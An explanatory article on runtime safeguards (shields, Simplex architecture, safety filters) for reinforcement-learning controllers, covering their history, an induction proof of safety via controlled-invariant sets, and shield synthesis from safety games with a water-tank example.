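# Safeguards that keep learned controllers safe at every stage of training

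## What does a safeguard around a learned controller do?

A safeguard is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks whether the machine could still avoid an accident after carrying out each command. If so, it lets the command through, and if not, it sends a different one. The controller may be a program, a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers were building safeguards by the mid-1990s to protect against faults in ordinary control software. Learned controllers have made the need more pressing, because nobody can check a large neural network line by line, and a controller that learns by trial and error tends to perform worst early in training.

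### Why a learner does dangerous things

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and seeing what happens. At each time step it observes the *state* of the system (for a drone, its position and speed), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts, or episodes, to make the expected *return* as large as possible:

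$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Training has *converged* when further training no longer changes the policy much.

The standard mathematical model of a controller interacting with its environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone over a city drawn as a grid. When the drone heads north from a cell close to a building, it arrives one cell to the north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the southwest wind carries it northeast, into the building.

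A learner starts with no information about $p$ or about which outcomes are bad, such as hitting a building. It gets this information by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict, which is called *exploration*. It alternates this with *exploitation*, which means taking the action that has looked best so far. Early in training the policy is close to random, so it is about as likely to fly the drone at the wall as away from it. A penalty for crashing doesn't prevent the first crash, because the learner has to crash to receive the penalty. A simulator can be restarted after that crash, but a real drone would be destroyed.

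More training doesn't reliably fix this. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava. On a slippery tile, the agent had a fixed 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for landing in the lava. The agent without a safeguard converged to a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A likely reason is that the reward penalizes falls but doesn't rule them out, so a short route can be worth an occasional fall. Agents whose safeguard blocked any action above a set risk of landing in the lava (1% in one version, 0.1% in another) reached a high reward early and fell in only a few times.

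In a second grid, an adversary could catch the agent, and the unguarded agent never learned to get away. These are toy worlds and the results are averages over five runs, so the numbers don't carry over to real machines, but they do make it hard to treat a good score as evidence of safe behaviour.

### One turn of the loop

Without a safeguard the loop is short: the policy picks an action, the system carries it out, and the learner gets back a new state and a reward. With a safeguard, one time step goes like this:

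1. Sensors measure the state and the policy picks a *proposed action*.
2. The safeguard predicts where that action would take the system, and checks whether a known way of staying safe would still work from there.
3. The system receives the *executed action*, which is the proposed one if it passed the check and a replacement if it didn't.
4. The system moves. The learner receives the new state and the reward and, in some designs, is also told which action the system really carried out.

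*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial released through the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the safeguard two objectives. It must keep the system safe and, as far as safety allows, it should keep the executed action close to the one the controller proposed.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses the example of a rover driving towards an obstacle. The rover's *fallback policy*, the trusted controller that takes over when needed, is full braking. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Suppose it can brake at 2 m/s², is driving at 4 m/s with an obstacle 5 m ahead, and the safeguard checks the proposed action ten times a second. The untrained policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the rover would be moving at 4.2 m/s with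 4.59 m of room and would need 4.41 m to stop, so the safeguard allows the acceleration. The policy then proposes the same acceleration again. This time the rover would be moving at 4.4 m/s with 4.16 m of room and would need 4.84 m to stop, so the safeguard brakes instead.

At that moment the rover is still more than four and a half metres from the obstacle, and a monitor that only checked for collisions would detect no problem. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time by any driver. So a safeguard has to keep the system inside a *safe set*, the states from which it can still avoid the *failure set*, the states that must never occur. Checking only for the failure set would miss states like the car's, where failure hasn't happened yet but is unavoidable.

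The safeguard can also act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions to pick from. The list for the rover's policy would have left out acceleration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described both arrangements. Offering a list requires a learning algorithm that can accept one. Correcting the action afterwards works with any algorithm, but the learner may then credit a reward to an action the system never carried out.

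### What the safeguard has to know

The safeguard needs a recent measurement of the state. At 4.2 m/s, a position reading that is a tenth of a second old is off by 42 cm, more than the 18 cm margin the rover had after its first acceleration. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for recent state estimates with justified bounds on their error, and for a check that finishes before the control deadline.

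The safeguard also needs a model of how the system moves. The model can leave out a great deal. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a drone's safeguard can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. But the model must include anything dangerous that the real system can do. Alshiekh and colleagues express this by requiring the model to be conservative with respect to the real process. For example, the arithmetic above is wrong if a wet floor halves the rover's braking.

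Someone has to specify the failure set, and the safeguard protects only against the failures in it. The failure set is separate from the reward, so the reward can change from one task to the next while a rule like "never hit a building" stays the same.

The last part is the fallback, which for a car is braking. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circular flight path for it, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Some safeguards have no separate fallback controller and use a precomputed list of safe actions for each state, but they too need at least one safe action in every state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that where no safe action exists, no shield can be computed, and the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirement, if the application allows it.

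The learner lacks all this knowledge. Someone has to supply it by hand, even though the point of learning was to do without it, because a learner that knows nothing about a cliff can discover it only by falling off it. Alshiekh and colleagues say that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with some outside knowledge. The safeguard uses that knowledge only for the part of the problem that requires it and leaves the rest, such as how to reach the goal quickly, to learning.

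The safeguard takes a state and a proposed action as input, and its check does not depend on how the policy works inside. The check is the same whether the action came from a finished network, a half-trained one or a random number generator. Lui Sha, one of the inventors of an early safeguard design, gives a medical example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. After surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine. No one can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses.

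Hobbs and colleagues conclude that checking the safeguard gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when the controller changes. This matters most for learned controllers, because a policy changes constantly during training. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. For example, a good safeguard will keep a rover safe even if its controller always commands it to accelerate, but the rover will spend its time stopped in front of obstacles.

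### Where the idea came from

The first of these designs, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was meant to help factories and the military replace old software without stopping the machines it ran. It had nothing to do with learning. The paper describes a factory where the line manager refused to install a better production process that research staff had found. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought production down.

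The usual protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and let the majority decide, but this failed when the software was upgraded. If only a minority of the computers got the new version, the others outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If the majority got it and it contained a bug, the system failed.

Their solution, the *Simplex architecture*, does not require the programs to agree. The new controller may behave differently from the old one as long as the plant stays within stated limits. If it doesn't, a trusted safety controller takes over. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even introducing bugs. They reported that performance could improve but not get worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control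 system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", and explained it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead.

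Control is harder to check than sorting, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is "correct". Sha argues that it is enough to check whether the simple controller could still cope with the state the command leads to. He finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

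In aerospace, this line of work is called *run time assurance*, and the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance is an example. Phan and colleagues extended Simplex to neural controllers. In the traditional version, the safety controller kept control permanently once it took over. Their version retrains the neural controller while the safety controller is active, and returns control to the neural controller when it is safe.

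Computer scientists who work on *formal methods*, which use mathematics to prove properties of software and hardware, arrived at a similar device from a different starting point. They already had programs that enforced rules on other running programs. One kind halted the offending program, another suppressed or inserted actions, and a third held actions back until they were known to be harmless. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) observed in *Shield Synthesis* that none of these methods suits hardware that must produce an output at every clock tick.

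Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing, with three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both go red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before green switches from one road to the other. A circuit that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three rules, so they required a *shield* to correct the output "only if necessary, and as little as possible", and generated it automatically from the rules.

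Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning two years later. They added a rough model of the environment so that the shield can plan ahead and, for example, slow a car long before it reaches a cliff. Their stated aim is safety in training and in use "regardless of how fast the learning process converges".

Control theorists had meanwhile been developing "safety frameworks", which pair a safe set of states with a controller that takes over at the set's edge. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, found that existing versions either couldn't handle large systems or tended to rule out too many safe states. At every step, their scheme searches for a short backup plan that starts with the learner's proposed action and ends in a region known to be safe. If it finds one, the system takes the action. Otherwise,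 the scheme looks for the closest action that has such a plan, and if there is none, it continues with the plan from an earlier step. They called this a "safety filter" and noted that it would work just as well on a human driver's commands.

### Why there are so many names

Hobbs and colleagues report that people in many fields have independently invented the idea, under names that include sandboxing, active safety, conflict resolution and emergency braking. Each field named the parts after the problem it started from.

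| Field | The safeguard | What it guards | The way to stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software architecture and aerospace | Simplex, run time assurance | complex, advanced or primary controller | safety, backup or recovery controller |
| Formal methods | shield | design (in hardware), agent (in learning) | the safe actions that the shield allows |
| Control theory | safety filter | learning-based controller or input | backup controller or backup trajectory |

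Papers sometimes use the same term for different things. Phan and colleagues use "baseline controller" for the trusted fallback, while Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names for the untrusted controller. The backups also differ in what they do. Some only perform a rescue and then return control, while others are meant to finish the job in place of the faulty controller, with lower performance.

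*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, tries to give each term its own meaning. In the survey, a shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, a safety filter changes it only as much as a safety condition requires, and run time assurance switches to a trusted backup when the system leaves a set operating range. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Hobbs and colleagues treat "shield" as the reinforcement-learning word for run time assurance, and Pranger and Könighofer describe one of their shields as a safety filter.

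The name is therefore a poor guide to how strong the protection is. Pranger and Könighofer's lava shields allowed a small risk, while the shield they used against the adversary allowed none. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against using one unqualified safety label for guarantees that may rest on a formal abstraction, on an assumed limit to disturbances, or only on hardware tests.

The split between fields has also limited the use of shielding. Pranger and Könighofer find that shielding is well studied but few people in reinforcement learning apply it. They attribute this largely to tools, because most learning experiments run in Python, while their own program for computing shields ran mainly from the command line and required a model in a specialist language that many practitioners don't know. Their new library lets practitioners compute shields in Python. It also writes the model automatically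 for the library's own grid worlds, but someone still has to build one for any other system.

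## Why does the guarantee not depend on training?

A car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², so it needs at least two seconds and 10 m to stop. If the wall is 8 m away, the car will hit it at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking, and no amount of training would let a policy avoid the crash. The argument that a safeguard can always keep the car out of such states does not rely on training.

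### The car's safe set

Call the distance to the wall $d$, the speed towards it $v$ and the strongest possible braking $b$. Braking to a standstill takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres. It can still avoid the wall exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The states that meet this condition make up the car's safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call the remaining crash-free states "inevitable" collision states.

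The margin, $m = d - v^2/(2b)$, is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully until it stopped. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, because each metre the car travels while braking also takes a metre off its stopping distance. A car whose margin is zero or more can therefore always keep it from going negative by braking fully. Anything gentler than full braking, including coasting, reduces the margin.

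Suppose the safeguard checks once every $\tau$ seconds and the policy proposes accelerating at $A$. By the next check the car will have travelled $v\tau + A\tau^2/2$ and will be moving at $v + A\tau$. The safeguard can allow this only if the car could still stop from there:

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{A\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) use a rearranged form of this condition for a car approaching a stop sign. They write the whole model in a logic whose proofs a computer can check. With $A = 2$ m/s² and ten checks a second, the car at 10 m/s may accelerate if the wall is at least 11.4 m away, and may coast if it is at least 11 m away. At exactly 10 m, only full braking is safe. The margin never grows while the car speeds up, so checking the end of the step also covers the moments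 in between.

### Controlled invariance

The car's safe set has a property that many other systems share: from every state in the set, at least one action (here, braking) keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call such a set *controlled invariant*. Write $S$ for the set, and $N(s,a)$ for all the states the system might be in one time step after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then $S$ is controlled invariant if

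$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } N(s,a) \subseteq S.$$

The safe actions in a state are all the actions that qualify:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : N(s,a) \subseteq S\}.$$

$N(s,a)$ is a set because the same action can have several outcomes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, start from a Markov decision process and include in the set every outcome that its probabilities allow. They want the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so a one-in-a-million gust of wind counts as much as the usual breeze.

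Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish controlled invariance from *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant if the system, running a fixed policy, never leaves it, so changing the policy may remove this property. Controlled invariance depends only on how the system moves and what its brakes, motors or rudders can do, so a training update can't remove it.

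A system usually has many controlled invariant sets. The states in which the car is parked clear of the wall form one, though not a very useful one. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set outside the failure set the *viability kernel*, and for the car it is the set given by $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is certain to avoid failure if it starts outside the kernel, although it may do so by chance. Engineers often can't compute the largest set for a complicated machine, so they use a smaller one. The guarantee holds for any controlled invariant set that contains no failure states, but the safeguard interferes more when the set is small.

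The check on actions may also err on the side of caution by rejecting a safe action, but it must never approve an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the actions that are safe from those that the safeguard can verify as safe.

### The proof

Suppose that $S$ is controlled invariant and contains no failure states, and that the system starts in $S$. At each time step $t$, the policy proposes an action. The safeguard executes it if it belongs to $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ and otherwise executes another action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$. We claim that the system never fails. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

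1. At time 0 the system is in $S$, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in $S$ at time $t$. Because $S$ is controlled invariant, $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ contains at least one action, so the safeguard always has something safe to execute.
3. Whatever the policy proposed, the executed action belongs to $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$. By the definition of a safe action, every state that could follow is in $S$, so the system is in $S$ at time $t+1$.
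4. The system is therefore in $S$ at every time step. $S$ contains no failure states, so no failure occurs.

The policy only proposes an action, and the proof assumes nothing about that proposal, the reward, the learning algorithm or the number of episodes so far. The guarantee therefore holds whether the policy is untrained, half-trained, retrained or faulty, and even if it changes between time steps, as it does during training. Oh and colleagues state their version for "any sequence of task policies", produced by any learning algorithm.

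Line 2 would fail if the safeguard checked only for collisions, because the car could reach a state with no good action left. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the car's monitor permits braking in every state and tests only acceleration, so the car always has a permitted action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) assume for the basic version of their algorithm that at least one action is always permitted.

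The induction also works without a formula for the safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state recoverable if a simulation of the fallback policy from that state reaches a known resting region within a set number of steps, without failing on the way. The safeguard executes the learned policy's action if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and moves the system one step along a path that the simulation has already checked, so the next state is recoverable in either case.

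Part of the fallback can then be a learned policy too. Bastani uses reinforcement learning to train the part that steers the robot towards rest. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the safeguard simulates where that policy would lead before relying on it. Only the controller for the resting region needs its own proof.

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) aim for the same independence from training in a different way. Their drone learns to hover by choosing from a short list of stabilizing control laws, each meant to keep it in a safe set, so nothing needs correcting afterwards. The induction works only if all the laws preserve the same set, but the published proof builds the set from a function that differs from law to law. The proof therefore shows that each law keeps the drone in its own set. That isn't enough when the policy switches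 between laws, because a drone inside one law's set may be outside another's.

### What the separation buys

The most obvious benefit is safety from the first training step, when the policy is at its worst. Krasowski and colleagues tested safeguards of this type on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms, and report that all of them were safe. These tests check the programming more than the theory, because the proof already rules out failure if a simulation stays within the safeguard's model. However, somebody must have the model and the safe set ready before training begins, since data that the learner gathers later can't protect its first steps.

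Engineers also needn't repeat the proof when the learner or its task changes. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues point out that safety cases based on statistics, such as millions of kilometres of test driving, need new evidence after even a slight modification. A policy in training changes with every update, so the statistical evidence would always be about an earlier policy.

In Bastani's experiment with a pole balanced on a moving cart, a policy trained on runs of 200 time steps kept the pole within its safety limit at that length without a safeguard. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unguarded policy was almost never within the limit, while the guarded version stayed safe throughout. Only the length of the runs changed, though Bastani presents this as a change in the environment. The physics and the failure set stayed the same. The longer runs were harder for the policy but did not weaken the safeguard's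 guarantee, because its proof has no time limit.

Other changes do require a new safeguard. Oh and colleagues say that one safeguard can serve any number of tasks only while the system's behaviour and the failure set stay the same. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², for example, stopping from 10 m/s takes 16.7 m instead of 10 m. A new rule, such as staying at least 2 m from the wall, requires a new safe set even though the car is the same. New obstacles are less of a problem if the safeguard takes their positions as input. Bastani's method does this by treating the surroundings as part of the state and simulating the fallback among the obstacles present.

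There is also less to verify. For the car, the check is a single inequality, whereas a direct proof about the policy would have to deal with a whole neural network. Bastani also points out that direct verification gives no way to repair a network that turns out to be unsafe.

The safeguard stays smaller for some machines than for others. Bastani notes that many methods that prove safety in advance for every state work only when a few numbers can describe the state. Practical safeguards also need rules that the proof leaves out, and someone has to verify those too. For example, Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that the F-16's ground-collision system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, and that the pilot must be able to interrupt it.

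### What the guarantee does depend on

The proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set. Both Bastani and Oh et al. assume this outright. It is easy to arrange in a simulator, because the programmer chooses where each episode begins. On a road, a driver might switch on the learned controller 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The safeguard would need to check the margin before accepting control, but that car would already be too close to stop. The proof also assumes that every command goes through the safeguard, so the guarantee would not hold if commands could reach the brakes or the motor another way.

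The proof also needs a model that covers everything dangerous the real system might do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model *conformant*, and say that methods with hard guarantees don't apply where nobody can supply one. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), the controller knows only an upper and a lower bound on the strength of its vehicle's brakes. To be certain of stopping, it has to assume the lower bound. Each stop gives it a noisy measurement of the brakes. Using these measurements lets it drive faster, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

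Other people's behavior is harder to model than brakes. Fulton and colleagues stress that the model must include every action that others might take. A pedestrian may step in front of a moving car, and a model that allows for this at every moment leaves few safe states apart from standing still. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken the requirement to *legal* or *passive* safety, under which the machine isn't blamed for unavoidable collisions that others cause. The induction still holds, but it proves only that the machine won't be at fault, so a collision remains possible.

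The safeguard must also determine the car's current state. The proof is stated in terms of $d$ and $v$, but a real car has only camera images and sensor readings. Fulton and colleagues make this point about their stop sign, whose position the system has to infer from visual input. If the measurement errors are bounded, the safeguard can allow for them by braking earlier. For example, if the distance reading may be off by 0.5 m and the speed reading by 0.2 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 10 m/s should start braking fully by the time its measured distance is 10.9 m, because it may really be going 10.2 m/s with only 10.4 m left.

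Without a bound on the error, the safeguard can itself be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation sensor could make the F-16's system roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Designers therefore add checks that readings arrive on time and fall within a reasonable range.

Computation takes time as well. If the car's safeguard ran twice a second instead of ten times, the gap it would need before allowing acceleration at 10 m/s would grow from 11.4 m to more than 17 m. When a check takes longer than planned, Bastani stops it and treats the action as unsafe. The proof still holds because the fallback was already known to work from the current state. But the fallback has to be ready without further calculation, and *Physical AI* adds that the safeguard must allow for delays in sensing and in switching to the fallback.

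Last, the failure set has to be complete. The car's safeguard will brake as hard as it can in front of a wall even with a lorry close behind, because a rear-end collision isn't in its failure set. Some rules also depend on the past, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Whether closing it now is a failure depends on when it opened, so the safeguard can enforce the rule only if the state includes a timer.

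### Safety without success

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee does not ensure that the controller performs its task. In the Atari game Road Runner, which Fulton and colleagues use as a test, the bird has to avoid a car and a coyote and pick up seed. The safeguard tracks the car and the coyote but not the seed, which affects only the reward, so the guarantee would hold even if the bird never ate any.

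Bastani's cart shows the same thing in a physical system. The cart was perfectly safe but hardly moved when its fallback could only hold the pole steady near rest, because it could not leave the small region where that fallback worked. Adding the learned policy that brings the cart back to rest let it travel much further, just as safely. It still didn't get as far as the unguarded policy did on the runs that policy had trained for.

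A safeguard can also create a new way to fail at the task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) includes simulations of a system that should settle at a target point. With the initial controller, the safeguard's corrections created extra resting points on the edge of the safe set, and the system got stuck at one of them from some starting positions. Training the controller further with the safeguard in place removed these points. Oh and colleagues prove that, under an ideal safeguard, a learner can come arbitrarily close to the best performance of any safe policy. Unlike the safety proof, this result requires the learning to converge.

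## How is a shield computed from a finite model?

The car's safe set came from a one-line formula. Most systems have no such formula. But if a system has finitely many states, or a finite model describes it well enough, a computer can find the safe set by searching. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to do this for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm takes written rules and a coarse model and produces a table of the safe actions in every state.

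The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield enforces only these rules. A learner has to find how to run the tank with the least energy, because nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

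### From rules to an automaton

The rules first have to go into *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the tank's rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
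\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

These are all *safety* rules, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because however long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can help with such goals indirectly, for example by keeping the drone from draining its battery on the way. Making the drone arrive is harder, because the shield may step in when the learner would soon have arrived on its own.

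A known procedure translates safety rules into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The tank's automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The shield needs this timer to enforce a rule about the past.

### The safety game

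The model of the tank is a second automaton that tracks the water level and permits every change the flow rates allow, but leaves out the heater. Combining the two automata gives states such as "valve open for one second, level 95". Alshiekh and colleagues count 602 of them, which matches six valve conditions times a hundred levels, plus two special states described below.

The algorithm then treats the combined model as a game between two players. In each round, the environment chooses what the water does and the controller sets the valve. The controller wins if the run never breaks a rule. A controller that wins even when the environment makes the worst possible choices is also safe when the water behaves normally. Koenighofer and colleagues turn their windy drone problem into a game in the same way, by removing the probability $p$ and letting the wind blow the drone northeast whenever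 that would do the most harm.

One of the two special states is the error state, where the controller has lost. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", stands for anything that is impossible under the model. The controller wins automatically there, because the shield is only meant to work on systems that fit the model. If the inlet really let in 3 litres a second, the shield could open the valve at level 93 and the tank could overflow three seconds later.

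### Solving the game for the tank

The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can win. It is the model's largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure states, so the induction proof for safe sets applies to it.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to find the winning region by working backwards. The algorithm first marks the failure states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the environment can move the system into a dangerous state, whatever the controller does. It repeats this step until there are no more states to mark, and the unmarked states are the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

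For the tank, counting in whole litres, the upper limit works out like this:

1. Level 100 is a failure.
2. Suppose the valve has to stay open for one more second. From level 98 or above, the tank could reach 100, and the controller can't prevent it, so these states are dangerous.
3. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, level 96 or above is dangerous, because the tank could reach 98 with one second still to go.
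4. Suppose the valve is closed, is free to open, and the level is 94. Opening it could lead to level 96 with two seconds to go, which is dangerous. Leaving it closed is fine, so the state stays in the winning region, but the shield removes "open" from its list of actions.

In the worst case, opening the valve adds 2 litres a second for three seconds before it can close, or 6 litres in total. From level 93, the tank reaches $93 + 6 = 99$, which is still below the limit, but from 94 it reaches $94 + 6 = 100$, which is not. So the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.

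At the lower end, a valve that closes has to stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. Closing at level 4 leaves at least 1 litre, and opening the valve again then keeps the level from falling, because at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out. Closing at level 3 could empty the tank, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4. A valve that has already been closed for three seconds can be opened at any time, so the shield has to open it only when the level is down to 1.

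None of these numbers appear in the rules. A monitor that enforced only the rules as written would let the valve open at level 98, and could then prevent an overflow only by wearing the valve.

### A list of actions or a correction

After computing the winning region, the algorithm uses it as the safe set and fills in the table with the safe actions for each state. The shield can then either give the learner the safe actions for the current state or correct the learner's choice afterwards. When it corrects a choice, the basic version always substitutes the same action in a given state, so the usual proofs that learning converges still apply.

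A fixed substitute action may suit the task poorly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner rank several actions and that the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one. The shield chooses a different action only if every ranked action is unsafe. The learner can also update its estimates for several actions at once, since it receives feedback on which ranked actions the shield rejected.

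Koenighofer and colleagues point out that several popular learning algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization and deep Q-learning, now have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. This makes the list easy to use in new projects. Correction is still the only option for a finished policy that nobody wants to retrain.

### Why the shield blocks only what it must

A shield that kept the valve shut at level 50 would be needlessly strict. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, given the model, their shield never restricts the controller more than safety requires.

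The shield blocks an action only if every shield that is safe on all systems fitting the model must also block it. A blocked action could lead outside the winning region, where the environment player can force a violation in a finite number of steps using only moves that the model permits. Suppose that in the real system, every permitted move has some chance of happening. This fits the model and everything observed so far, so it can't be ruled out. If the controller took the blocked action in such a system, a violation would have a positive probability whatever the controller did next.

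The proof does not show how accurately the model describes the real tank. If the real inlet never let in more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at level 94 would bring the tank to 98.5 litres at most. The shield would still forbid it, because the model allows 2 litres a second. A model with a lower inflow limit would make the shield less strict, but someone would have to justify that limit.

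### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on five small problems, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Problem | What the shield enforced | Time to compute | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes into walls, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations; best path found by one version only |
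| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | no violations, similar scores |
| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 s | best policy reached much sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, a learner with no shield but large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top reward that the others did. On the 15×9 grid, every shielded version was safe, but the way the shield corrected actions affected which path the learner found. The version that ranked three actions and received no penalty when corrected found the best path, while versions that proposed a single action or were penalized learned a worse one.

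The car's shield received only one input, which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. In *Seaquest*, the learner saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure these. The grid models were exact copies of the grids, so those two experiments couldn't show how much a coarse model reduces performance.

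### How large a game can a computer solve?

Each extra component multiplies the number of states. Two independent tanks like this one would have about 360,000 combined states, and three would have more than 200 million. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. The first remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's heater.

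Complicated rules also make the game larger. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) notes that the size of the automaton for a robot's task can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The paper's own method learns a small automaton from demonstrations instead. Its main computational burden is the size of the game, especially with several other agents. The paper suggests using decision diagrams, which store large sets of states compactly without listing each one.

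Rules about how smoothly a machine moves also take a lot of computation, because the shield has to keep track of past positions. If a state records only a car's current position, the shield needs the previous position to work out the speed, and the one before that to work out the acceleration. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, prove that a rule involving the $k$-th derivative can require the shield to store the last $k$ positions. The worst-case computing time grows as the number of possible positions raised to the power $k+1$.

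Their remedy is to solve the game for the position limits first, then the speed limits, then acceleration and so on, discarding at each stage every motion that has already failed. On a grid of 540 by 120 positions, with limits up to the fourth derivative, this took 24 seconds on a laptop, while two simpler methods exceeded the one-minute timeout. But with a faster car and slightly looser limits, the early stages discarded nothing and all three methods timed out.

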